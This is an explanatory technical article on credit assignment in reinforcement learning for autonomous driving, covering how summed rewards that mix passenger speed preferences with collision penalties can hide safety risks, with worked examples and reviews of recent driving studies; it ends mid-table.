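# Credit assignment when a driving reward mixes user preference with safety

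## Rewards, returns and credit assignment in a driving agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers driving tasks from lane keeping to navigation through a whole city. Training usually takes place in a simulator because the agent needs far more driving experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads.

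A driving reward has to cover arriving, avoiding crashes, riding smoothly and obeying the law, and it may also cover driving in the style the passenger likes. Most designers score each of these separately and add the scores into a single number, called a composite reward. The agent must then work out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward or penalty, a problem known as credit assignment. A composite reward makes this harder because a good total can come from any of its parts.

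### A passenger in a hurry

A passenger is late for a train and has picked the fastest driving style the car offers. The road has one lane each way. A car ahead is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) where the limit is 15 (54 km/h), so each kilometre behind it takes about 33 seconds longer than at the limit. The agent can keep its present gap, close up on the slow car, or pull into the oncoming lane and overtake. Closing up saves almost no time by itself and leaves less room if the driver ahead brakes, though it may please a passenger who wants the driving to feel urgent. Overtaking saves time but puts people coming the other way at risk.

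The standard vocabulary fits this scene as follows. E stands for an average over everything that might happen next, and t counts time steps.

| Term | Notation | In the scene |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | The agent's own speed, the gap, the slow car's speed, any oncoming traffic |
| Action | a | One brief command to accelerate, brake or steer |
| Policy | π(a∣s) | The probability of each action in a given state: the agent's driving habits |
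| Reward | rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) | The score for a single step |
| Discount factor | γ, from 0 to 1 | How much a reward one step later counts, compared with one now |
| Return | Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | What the rest of the drive earns, with later rewards shrunk |
| Value function | V(s) = E[Gₜ∣s], Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ∣s, a] | The return to expect behind the slow car, and the return to expect there after a given action, such as pulling out |
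| Temporal-difference error | δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | How far one step changed the outlook: negative when an oncoming van comes into view |
| Advantage | A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) | How much better pulling out is than the policy's average action here |

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with many copies of the same policy sharing the road. The state contains the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the positions of 200 pieces of road, and the agent's own speed and next two waypoints. Ten times a second, the policy picks one of seven accelerations, from −4 to +4 m/s², and one of thirteen steering angles, so a six-second overtaking manoeuvre takes sixty actions. Li and colleagues describe other designs in which the policy chooses a whole manoeuvre, such as a lane change,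 and a separate controller handles the steering, so the policy makes far fewer decisions.

At ten steps per second, a small change in the discount factor γ greatly changes the weight of a future crash. A crash ten seconds away counts 37% as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.99, and 90% as much when γ = 0.999.

Advantage is the quantity that most directly changes behaviour. In an invented example, an agent estimates a return of 2.0 for keeping the gap, 2.3 for closing it and 1.1 for overtaking, and currently does these 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The value of the state is the weighted average of these returns, 1.91. Subtracting it from each return gives advantages of +0.09, +0.39 and −0.81. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind the Tartu agents, makes actions with a positive estimated advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. This agent will therefore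 close the gap more often, but one cannot tell from the +0.39 alone which part of the reward produced it.

All of these values are averages over the traffic that the agent met in training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested agents that had trained among copies of themselves. Their collision rates were low among those copies but not among cars driven by a simple rule-based car-following model. This was true both for a reward that covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and for one that also covered comfort and lane alignment. The value an agent learns for overtaking among polite drivers is therefore a poor guide to overtaking among stubborn ones.

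### Which action caused the crash

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define credit assignment as estimating, from experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They take the question from Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Their introductory example is a small maze in which the first move determines the result. Every later move is optimal because no alternative does better, but none affects the outcome.

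A failed overtake is similar. The agent pulls out, a van appears, the agent brakes hard, and the two vehicles collide four seconds, or forty actions, after the car left its lane. Pulling out did most to cause the crash, and the braking probably softened it. But many learning methods use closeness in time as a stand-in for cause, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out, so the actions just before an outcome, in this case the braking, receive most of the credit or blame.

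This happens through the temporal-difference error. In the simplest version of the method, the first crash lowers the estimated value of only the last state before impact. The next time the agent passes through the state before that one, it lowers its estimate there too, because the state that follows now has a low value. The reduction spreads back one step per visit and must cover forty steps to reach the decision to pull out. Methods that use longer stretches of the drive spread it faster, but their estimates are noisier because they also include everything else that happened in those four seconds.

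Luck also makes credit hard to assign, because most overtakes on a quiet road end well, including some reckless ones. An exact Q would weigh the rare crash correctly against the lucky passes, but an estimate based on a hundred crash-free passes would leave out the risk of a crash. Pignatelli and colleagues describe Q as a measure of statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, which is easier to learn than causation but less reliable when conditions change. They also review methods that try to separate an action's effect from what would have happened anyway.

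They also warn against confusing delayed rewards with sparse ones, which arrive rarely. Closing the gap to the car ahead involves both problems. A gap closed now may matter only eight seconds later, when the driver ahead brakes. That driver also hardly ever brakes hard, so on nearly every drive the shorter gap makes no difference. A learner that handles delay perfectly still gets almost no data on what happens when the driver does brake hard. If the agent has never had such a crash, better credit assignment won't help, because the agent has no experience of the crash to learn from.

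### Which objective the score came from

The question of which objective earned a good score arises at every single step. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of published driving rewards into four categories:

- **Safety:** usually a penalty for a collision, sometimes larger at higher speed, sometimes joined by a penalty for getting too close.
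- **Progress:** distance covered, speed, or reaching the destination. Three of the reviewed works also reward overtaking as such.
- **Comfort:** penalties for strong acceleration, for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or for rough steering.
- **Traffic rules:** staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit, giving way.

User preference is not among them. A designer who wants a "hurry" setting can add it as a fifth term, which gives

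r = w₁·r_safety + w₂·r_progress + w₃·r_comfort + w₄·r_rules + w₅·r_preference

where each w is a weight that sets how much its term counts. Most of the works that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed use no weights at all and simply add the terms, which amounts to setting every w to one. Where weights appear, designers tune them by hand or infer them from recordings of expert drivers.

The Tartu reward is an example of such a sum. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, and waypoints lie about five seconds apart at the speed limit. Each step of movement along the road earns up to 0.00025, while each step with acceleration above 3 m/s² incurs a penalty of up to 0.01. A collision with another vehicle incurs a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. Sisask and colleagues draw most of these weights at random for each agent to fill the simulated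 streets with a mix of cautious and careless drivers.

Ignoring the much smaller terms for movement and lane position, a drive that smoothly reaches four waypoints earns 1.0. A drive that reaches six waypoints with five seconds of harsh acceleration also earns 1.0 (1.5 − 0.5), so an agent that receives only the total cannot tell the two apart. With C = 1, hitting a car at 15 m/s subtracts 2.5, the reward for ten waypoints, and ends the drive, so the agent also loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. With C = 0.1, the same crash subtracts 0.25, the reward for one waypoint.

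A trained agent may overtake recklessly because the reward function scored the risky drive higher than a safer one (a specification failure), or because the penalty was sufficient but the training algorithm did not attribute it to its cause (an attribution failure). The behaviour can look the same in both cases.

### Why the safety term is mostly silent

A thirty-second drive in the Tartu simulator has 300 steps, and the comfort and movement terms apply at every step. A crash that ends the drive can happen at most once, and usually doesn't happen if the agent drives moderately well. The agent therefore gets constant feedback about speed and smoothness but almost none about collisions, and the collision feedback becomes rarer as its driving improves.

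*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) shows that if accidents have probability p, the accident penalty r must be far larger than 1/p to outweigh ordinary rewards, and the variance of the return then grows with pr². Suppose ordinary driving earns about one point per drive and one drive in 10,000 ends in a crash. The penalty must then be well above 10,000, say 100,000. At that level, the crash penalty averages 10 points per drive, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. A batch of 1,000 drives has a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case the agent gets no signal that its driving is unsafe. In most of the remaining batches, a single penalty far outweighs all the other rewards.

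A bigger penalty thus corrects the ranking of safe and risky driving but makes the signal noisier. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the same problem in training data generally. Most driving scenarios are not safety-critical, so training on them does little for safety, and the few informative events give such a noisy estimate of the direction of improvement that it can mislead the learner.

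Agents that learn by copying recorded drivers have a similar problem. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested two versions of one driving model behind a car that slows to a stop. The version trained by self-play, among copies of itself, anticipated the slowdown, reduced speed and steered round the stopped car. The version trained to imitate recorded drivers never learned to brake and avoid the car because its training included too few of the dangerous moments before a stop.

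### Who has a stake in the drive

The composite reward treats all its terms as the same kind of thing, and the people affected might object. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists the parties with an interest in how a car drives: passengers, nearby pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, the occupants of other cars, manufacturers, regulators and society at large. The weight each deserves may differ with the region and its driving culture.

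Comfort and progress up to the speed limit are mostly for the passenger to decide. A passenger may reasonably choose brisk acceleration over gentle, or a longer route with a clear road over a wait behind the slow car. The driver in front also depends on the gap, so a passenger can fairly ask for a longer gap than safety requires but not a shorter one. People in the oncoming lane didn't choose the fast setting, and they gain nothing from the passenger's satisfaction to make up for the added risk.

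In October 2025 Tesla introduced a speed profile named "Mad Max", which brings higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing "Hurry" profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025). Carrier Management (2025) reported that the US road safety regulator asked Tesla for information after some drivers wrote on social media that cars in this mode may exceed posted speed limits. The regulator added that the human driver remains fully responsible. A speed profile need not be a weight in a reward function, but the designer of either has to decide how much a customer's choice may affect other people's safety.

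### CARLA and the Driving Score

Much of the evidence on trained driving agents comes from CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Each entrant's software drives set routes through staged situations such as merging traffic or a pedestrian in the road. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the main metric, the Driving Score, as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by 1/(1 + the sum of infraction coefficients). Hitting a pedestrian has a coefficient of 1.0, hitting a vehicle 0.70 and running a red light 0.40. A completed route with one vehicle collision scores 100/1.7, or about 59. Driving much slower than nearby traffic also lowers the score, but the score doesn't measure comfort or whether passengers got the driving style they asked for.

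Older results were scored under a different rule, which multiplied the score by a fixed factor for each infraction. *TransFuser* (2022) gives the factor for hitting a vehicle as 0.60, so two such collisions left 36 points, compared with about 42 under the present formula. CARLA changed the rule in March 2025 because entrants had found that stopping partway could score better than finishing the route and risking more infractions.

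The Driving Score also combines several measures into one number, so it can hide as much as a summed reward does. Sisask and colleagues tested two network designs on the routes of the older Leaderboard 1.0, and the designs scored 30 and 29. The first completed 56% of the average route, frequently left the road and hit other vehicles eight times as often as the second. The second completed 84% and ran red lights almost twice as often as the first.

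## What a single summed reward tells the learner about each action

An agent trained on a composite reward adjusts its behaviour using only the total. The arithmetic of one update shows how much information about the individual terms remains in that total, and how an agent can learn to follow the vehicle ahead too closely even when the penalty for a crash is very large.

### One update in a value-based method

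Value-based methods estimate Q(s, a) and mostly pick the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the best known of them, changes one estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, "max" picks the highest estimate available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate.

In the example of the hurried passenger's car, the estimate for closing the gap is 2.3. Suppose the agent closes up a little, earns 0.1 for progress and 0.1 for preference, and reaches a state where the best estimate is 2.4. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.2 + 0.99 × 2.4 = 2.576, which is 0.276 above the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is about 2.328.

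If the same step had instead received 0.1 for progress, 0.4 for preference and −0.3 for getting too close, the total would still be 0.2 and the new estimate would still be 2.328. The update would be the same even though the designer's penalty for dangerous gaps applied in this case and not in the first.

### One update in a policy-gradient method

Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions directly. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives the standard formula:

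∇J = E[Σ ∇log π(aₜ∣sₜ) · Aₜ]

J is the average return, and changing the policy's parameters in the direction ∇J raises J fastest. The factor ∇log π(aₜ∣sₜ) is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The advantage Aₜ sets the size of the change and reverses its direction when Aₜ is negative.

In the earlier example, the agent closed the gap 30% of the time, and closing had an advantage of +0.39. For a simple policy with one adjustable score per action, an update with step size 0.1 raises that 30% to 30.9%. An advantage of −0.39 would have lowered it to 29.1%. The reward affects the update only through the advantage, which is a single number.

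### What the addition hides

Write Vᵢ for the value computed from reward term i alone. For a fixed policy,

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + … + wₙVₙ(s)

because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The same holds for Q and for the advantage. An advantage of +0.39 might therefore consist of +0.60 from preference and −0.21 from safety, or of +5.00 and −4.61. The second mix describes a far more dangerous action, and both cause the same update.

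The identity fails once each term is evaluated under its own best policy. If closing the gap scores 2 on preference and −5 on safety, while keeping the gap scores 0 on both, the best achievable preference is 2 and the best achievable safety is 0, but no single policy achieves both.

Summing the rewards would do no harm if the value estimates were exact and the weights right, since the best action is the one with the highest total, whatever its parts. It becomes a problem when the estimates are noisy and one part is much noisier than the rest. *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a driving system from the car maker Xiaomi, criticizes the single return for mixing rare crashes, rare arrivals and continual driving-quality scores in one target, and keeps a separate value estimate for each term. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that training on a single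 number limits an agent's ability to separate what each objective contributed.

### A reward that favours the risk

Suppose that following the car ahead closely earns 2 preference points per trip and carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash, while keeping a safe gap earns 0 points and never leads to a crash. If the penalty for a crash is C points, the expected return of following closely is 2 − C/1,000 per trip.

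With C = 1,000, the expected crash penalty is 1 point, so following closely still earns 1 point more on average than keeping a safe gap. An agent that learns perfectly will follow closely and crash about once every thousand trips. This is a specification failure, so a better algorithm or more training data would only make the agent take the risk more reliably. The penalty must exceed 2,000 for keeping a safe gap to earn more.

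### A sound reward that the learner misreads

With C = 5,000 the expected cost is 5 points, and following closely earns −3. Safety should win comfortably. But the learner has to estimate that −3 from the trips it has driven, and 500 trips of close following can turn out as follows:

| Crashes in 500 trips | Probability | Average points per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | +2 |
| 1 | 30% | −8 |
| 2 | 8% | −18 |
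| 3 or more | 1% | −28 or lower |

None of these averages is near −3. The most likely one is +2, and a learner that receives that average will follow closely more often. The reward ranks the two actions correctly, so this is an attribution failure.

An agent that keeps driving may correct itself, because the more often it follows closely, the sooner it has its first crash, but an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't correct itself this way.

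### How many trips the learner needs

A standard error measures how far an average typically lies from the true value by chance. Statisticians often treat a difference as real only if it is at least two standard errors.

On each trip the penalty falls with probability p = 0.001, so the standard deviation per trip is C√(p(1 − p)), or about 158 points when C = 5,000. After n trips the standard error of the average is 158/√n. The true difference between the two actions is 3 points, so the learner needs

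3 = 2 × 158/√n, which gives n ≈ 11,100.

That many trips include about 11 crashes on average. Even then, in about one of every seventy attempts, there are four crashes or fewer by chance, and the estimate ranks following closely above keeping the safe gap.

A designer who sees the agent tailgating may want to raise the penalty. The general formula, with a preference gain of 2, is

n = 4C²p(1 − p)/(Cp − 2)²

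As C grows, the 2 stops mattering, C² cancels, and n approaches 4(1 − p)/p, or about 4,000.

| Crash penalty | Expected cost per trip | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | No number is enough: the reward favours the risk |
| 3,000 | 3 | 36,000 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 11,100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 6,200 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 4,200 |
| Without limit | Without limit | 4,000 |

Raising the crash penalty from 3,000 to 10,000 helps a great deal. Raising it further helps little, because the noise grows as much as the signal. The learner is then effectively counting crashes, and the expected number of crashes must be about four for the count to be two standard errors above zero.

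These figures are optimistic. Real agents sometimes crash even with a safe gap, and their returns vary for many reasons besides crashes. They also encounter short gaps in thousands of different situations, and what their networks learn in one may not generalize to others.

### Rarity at the scale of modern simulators

A simulator can run far more drives than a test fleet. The driving policy in *DriveZero* trains on 196,608 simulated drives at once, each 22 seconds long. A crash that happens in 1 of every 1,000 drives would occur about 197 times per batch on average, but a one-in-a-million crash would be missing from 82% of batches. Larger batches therefore include rarer crashes, but the rarest will still be missing from most of them.

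*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* proves a lower bound on how fast the variance of a learner's estimates grows as safety-critical events become rarer, assuming that only those events carry useful information and everything else averages to zero. If critical events make up a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the data, an estimate of the best direction of improvement that uses all the data has at least 10ʳ times the variance of one that uses only the critical events. If 1 in 1,000 events is critical, the variance is at least 1,000 times as large. The proof also assumes that the size of a data point's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical, which is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random.

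The 2022 preprint of *"Curse of rarity"* explains that training on crashes alone may not be enough, because the learner also needs near misses, where the car got into trouble and escaped, to compare penalties with rewards. Near misses are also much easier to find. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test facility, says they are a thousand times as frequent as crashes in simulated testing. Training on both crashes and near misses improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity.

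Another remedy is to make the dangerous event happen more often. The car ahead rarely brakes hard in the recordings DriveZero uses, so the simulator selects 3% of the vehicles directly ahead at the start of a drive to do so. Each selected vehicle has a 5% chance per step of braking to a stop at up to 10 m/s². At five steps a second, nearly all of them do this before the drive ends.

This gives the learner many more examples, but it also changes the trade-off. In the worked case, with a penalty of 1,000, tripling the frequency of hard braking would raise the expected penalty for following closely from 1 to 3, and the agent would learn to keep a safe gap. The reward would still favour close following in ordinary traffic, so more training there could bring the tailgating back.

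### The effect of delay

So far the penalty has counted in full. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty five seconds later counts for 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of its full value. If the preference points arrive immediately, the expected penalty for following closely falls from 5 points to about 3, and keeping a safe gap scores only 1 point more on average. The learner then needs about 35,000 trips, three times as many as before.

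If the crash comes more than about nine seconds after the agent closes the gap, the discounted cost drops below 2 and following closely has the higher return. The penalty is still 5,000, but the failure is now in the problem specification. Knox and colleagues count the discount factor and the time-step length as parts of that specification, and this example shows why a designer should state them along with the reward.

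*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounting is also one reason the last actions before a crash get most of the blame. A last-second swerve receives nearly the full penalty of 5,000, while the earlier decision to close the gap receives about 3,000.

Many algorithms reduce the signal from delayed rewards further than discounting alone does. Generalised advantage estimation, a common way to compute advantages, multiplies each later temporal-difference error by an extra factor λ for every step of delay. This reduces noise but makes the estimate rely more on the value function. DriveZero uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 at five steps a second. Over five seconds, discounting alone leaves 78% of the signal, and the two factors together leave 22%. At ten steps a second, the two factors together would leave 5%.

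The missing part can still reach the early action through the value function, once that function has learned that a short gap lowers the expected return. It learns this from crashes, so the rarity of crashes and the delay between the action and the crash make each other's effects worse.

### Small groups of trial drives

Some newer methods do without a value function. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which became popular for training language models, makes several attempts from the same starting point and compares them with one another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give its advantage for a summed reward as

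A = (total reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

If each drive has a 1% risk of a crash, about 96% of groups of four drives will contain no crash (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). The drives in those groups differ only in progress, comfort and preference, so the update favours whichever one pleased the passenger most.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Suppose two of the four drives follow closely and two keep a safe gap. Without a crash they score 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the close-following drives get advantages of +0.87 each. If one of those two crashes and incurs a penalty of 5,000, its advantage is −1.5 and the other three drives get +0.5 each. A penalty of 50,000 would give almost the same four advantages, so the size of the penalty barely affects the update.

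Following closely has an average advantage of about +0.84 across many such groups, although its true expected return at this crash risk is 2 − 50 = −48. More data would not help, because the learner is converging on the wrong answer. Leaving out the division would restore the correct ranking on average, but the noise would remain.

Liu and colleagues found the same loss of information in experiments on language models. With two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, total scores of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. They propose normalising each reward separately before adding them. They also found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often optimises the easy one regardless of the weights. In a driving reward, preference is probably the easy one, since the agent can earn it on every trip. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning,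 proves more generally that GRPO's advantage depends on the separate rewards only through their weighted sum.

The rewards in a group can also provide no learning signal. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used GRPO with groups of eight answers to train a model to answer questions about driving scenes. During training, the share of groups in which all eight answers earned the same reward rose to 100%. Every advantage in such a group is zero, even when all eight answers to a difficult scene are wrong.

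### Telling the two failures apart

To find out which failure made an agent tailgate, one has to examine the reward separately from the learner. Knox and colleagues recommend comparing trajectories to check that, when people agree one drive is better than another, the reward ranks the two the same way. The same idea can be used to test a trained agent.

1. Collect situations in which the trained agent follows too closely.
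2. Build a safe alternative, for example the same policy with an enforced minimum gap.
3. Run both from the same starting points, in the traffic used for training.
4. Score both with the same reward and the same discount factor, and compare the average returns.

If the tailgating agent scores higher, the reward is wrong and the designer has to change it. If the safe alternative scores higher, the reward was sound but the learner failed to find that behavior, so the problem is in the training data, the value function or the algorithm. The designer can confirm this by comparing the learner's estimate for closing the gap with the measured average. An estimate of +2 against a measured −3 shows that the learner did not learn the penalty.

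Running the test on ordinary trips brings back the sampling problem, because measuring the −3 takes about 11,000 trips. Splitting the risk into two parts takes far fewer runs. Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard on 1 trip in 100, and a short gap turns 1 in 10 of those events into a crash. The tester can force the hard braking in every run, measure how often a crash follows, and multiply that rate by the frequency of hard braking in traffic records. About 100 forced runs then separate the two actions by two standard errors. The result depends on the accuracy of the recorded frequency. If hard braking really happened on 1 trip in 300, the expected penalty would be 1.7 and the reward would favour following closely.

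### What driving studies have measured

Few driving studies from 2025 and 2026 measure whether the learner credits the right actions for its reward, and most of the evidence is indirect. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared its method with several expert-designed summed rewards. One of them produced high collision rates throughout training, and the paper concludes that this reward puts efficiency above safety. That may be right, but a sound reward could produce the same collision rates if the learner failed to trace it to the right actions. Scoring a safe drive under that reward would show which explanation is correct.

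In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) comes closer to isolating the learner. He trained seven agents on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset with the same algorithm and the same weighted-sum reward, and varied only how often each recording was used in training. The baseline agent, trained with uniform sampling, collided in 16.0% of test scenarios. The best agent, trained more often on moments where five simpler models disagreed about what to do, collided in 5.5%.

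The reward did not change, so it cannot explain the difference, and most of the baseline's collisions were avoidable under that same reward. This is the best evidence here that attribution failures matter in practice. However, the agents also learned partly by imitating the recorded drivers, and the new sampling changed which drivers' actions they imitated, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attribution.

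*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) builds attribution into training. It studies cooperating vehicles that merge onto a motorway among simulated human drivers, where the vehicle in danger is often not the one that caused the danger. For each possible action, a model generates eight possible responses from the surrounding traffic and estimates the risk from the worst of them. The method then compares the risk of a vehicle's behaviour with that of a safer reference policy and attributes only the excess to the vehicle. This resembles the test above, with a safe alternative as the baseline, but it compares predicted risk instead of return.

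In dense traffic, Teng and colleagues' method had a crash rate 56% lower than that of the best competing method. They also changed how the vehicles model one another and how the policy updates, so the lower crash rate does not measure how accurate the attributions were. Their method divides blame among vehicles but does not separate a passenger's preference from safety within one vehicle's reward.

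## Deciding how a user's preference enters the reward

A "hurry" setting can change a reward in several ways. It can add points for speed and leave the collision penalty alone. It can also reduce the weight of that penalty, or loosen the definition of a dangerous gap so that the penalty applies less often. The passenger presses the same button in every case, so anyone judging a design should check which parts of the safety term the setting can change.

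A user's preference can also affect safety indirectly. An agent's choices depend on the ratios between the reward weights, so doubling every other weight has the same effect as halving the weight on safety. A setting that only adds reward for speed can therefore reduce the influence of the collision penalty without changing the penalty itself.

### A fixed core with adjustable style

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, put the safety term where the passenger cannot change it. At each step their agent receives five numbers instead of one:

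r = (r_core, r_aggressiveness, r_comfort, r_speed, r_efficiency)

The core covers collisions, leaving the road, lane keeping, progress along the route and speeding. The passenger sets a preference weight λ for each of the other four. These weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

During training, the program draws new preference weights at random for each drive and gives them to the policy along with the camera image, so one network learns to drive under every mixture. A second network estimates five Q-values, one for each part of the reward, and the algorithm multiplies the style values by the preference weights before it compares actions. The algorithm also replays old drives under different weights, which should help with rare crashes because the agent can then use a crash on a sporty drive to learn about comfortable ones.

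If the core has a constant weight of one, the agent picks the action with the highest

Q_core + λ₁Q_aggressiveness + λ₂Q_comfort + λ₃Q_speed + λ₄Q_efficiency

Suppose that closing the gap to the car ahead, compared with keeping it, changes the core value by −0.5, aggressiveness by +0.8 and comfort by −0.3. If a passenger puts all the preference weight on aggressiveness, the total change is +0.3 and the agent closes the gap. If the passenger splits the weight evenly between aggressiveness and comfort, the total is −0.25 and the agent keeps the gap. The passenger's choice of weights therefore changes the agent's safety margin, even though the core stays the same.

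The design limits this because the preference weights sum to 1, so the style part of the reward is a weighted average of four numbers and can't exceed the largest. To find the worst case for any two drives, a designer only has to check the four settings that put all the weight on one style.

### What the aggressiveness term pays for

Surmann and colleagues define the aggressiveness term as

r_aggressiveness = 0.10·|forward acceleration| + 0.10·|sideways acceleration| + 0.30·|yaw rate| − 0.20·|change in forward acceleration|

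where the yaw rate is how fast the car is turning. The vertical bars ignore the sign, so hard braking earns as much as hard acceleration. The last part discourages flicking between throttle and brake.

The core, meanwhile, penalises abrupt changes of steering and throttle, so it partly conflicts with the sporty reward. Taking a long bend fast earns the sporty reward without any abrupt movement. Steering abruptly into a corner also earns it but incurs the core's penalty, so the net result depends on the relative sizes of the reward and the penalty.

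Those numbers are not obviously safe. On a right turn at a T-junction, the agent reached a sideways acceleration of 4.2 m/s² under full aggressiveness, compared with 0.9 m/s² under full comfort. If the formula takes acceleration in these units, 2.4 seconds of cornering at 4.2 m/s² earns about 10 points. An agent that hits another vehicle loses a little over 5 points, plus 5 for ending the drive and whatever it would have earned afterwards. The core's penalty for unnecessary idling is also odd. It is 3.5 points per step, so an agent loses more for three idle steps than from those two penalties combined. Passengers can't change the core, but its designer may have set these values badly.

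The settings changed the driving as intended. Across 480 test drives in CARLA, raising the aggressiveness weight from 0 to 1 significantly increased average acceleration and jerk, and raising the comfort weight reduced jerk. At the T-junction, the agent stayed in its lane and reached the goal under all four pure styles.

The safety results are harder to interpret because each figure is an average over 540 preference settings. The best version completed 57% of the average route, with a Driving Score of 42 under CARLA's older rule. Its rate of collisions with vehicles (collisions divided by the duration of the drive, times 100) was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Surmann and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps avoiding collisions while it adapts its style. Without results for each setting, though, we can't tell whether the collision rate was 0.40 at all of them or, for example,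 0.30 at nine tenths of them and 1.30 at the most aggressive tenth.

The low Driving Score is weak evidence about the reward. Using a simpler image-processing network with the same reward lowered the score to 19, so much of the shortfall probably comes from limits on what the agent could see and learn.

### An instruction that moves the safety term

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, let the passenger's words change the safety term itself. Their model takes camera images and an instruction such as "I'm late for work", and they fine-tune it with the reward

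R = w_s·R_safety + w_e·R_efficiency + w_c·R_comfort

The safety part uses time-to-collision, the seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction.

| Part | Score at each step | Set by the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 if time-to-collision is at least β, otherwise 0 | w_s and β |
| Efficiency | exp(−α·∣v − v_pref∣): 1 at the preferred speed, less the further the speed v is from it | w_e and v_pref |
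| Comfort | 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits, otherwise 0 | w_c and the limits |

A large language model proposes these numbers based on the instruction and a description of the traffic situation, within upper bounds for each style. Human experts then review them. An instruction to drive aggressively raises w_e and v_pref and lowers β.

Lowering β, the time-to-collision threshold, loosens what counts as safe. A car 12 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 2.4 seconds, so it scores 0 for safety if β is 3 seconds and 1 if β is 2. An aggressive agent can therefore get the same safety score as a cautious one while leaving less room. The formula also has no separate collision penalty, so when β is 2 seconds, a time-to-collision of 1.9 seconds scores the same as one of 0.1.

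The weights decide whether speed can buy off a safety failure. Take two equally comfortable actions: a risky one at the preferred speed, which scores w_e, and a slower safe one with efficiency score E, which scores w_s + w_e·E. The risky action wins when

w_s < w_e(1 − E)

This can happen when an instruction raises w_e above w_s, but not while w_s is at least as large as w_e. With weights of 0.25 for safety and 0.50 for efficiency, and E = 0.3, the risky action scores higher, 0.50 to 0.40.

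Even with nearly equal weights, the reward can discourage hard braking that safety requires, because hard braking can fail the comfort test. Wang and colleagues also trained a version with fixed weights of 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort. Suppose braking hard passes the safety test but fails the comfort test, while continuing at the preferred speed passes comfort but fails safety. Continuing scores 0.65 and braking scores 0.35 + 0.35E, where E is braking's efficiency score. Braking therefore scores higher only if E is above 0.86, which means the car hardly slows down. Designers can avoid this specification failure by setting emergency comfort limits loose enough to allow hard braking.

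Training uses GRPO with groups of four candidate actions, so the safety score has no effect when all four fall on the same side of the threshold.

### What the style gain costs

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes, and ended each route at the first collision. The efficiency column is the benchmark's own measure of pace.

| Reward weights | Instruction | Driving Score | Routes completed successfully | Efficiency |
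|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Aggressive | 82.19 | 70.97% | 253.10 |
| Fixed | Neutral | 81.96 | 70.63% | 247.77 |
| Fixed | Conservative | 81.48 | 71.05% | 246.80 |
| Set by instruction | Aggressive | 79.50 | 67.36% | 281.56 |
| Set by instruction | Neutral | 82.03 | 70.95% | 244.98 |
| Set by instruction | Conservative | 82.72 | 71.56% | 237.06 |

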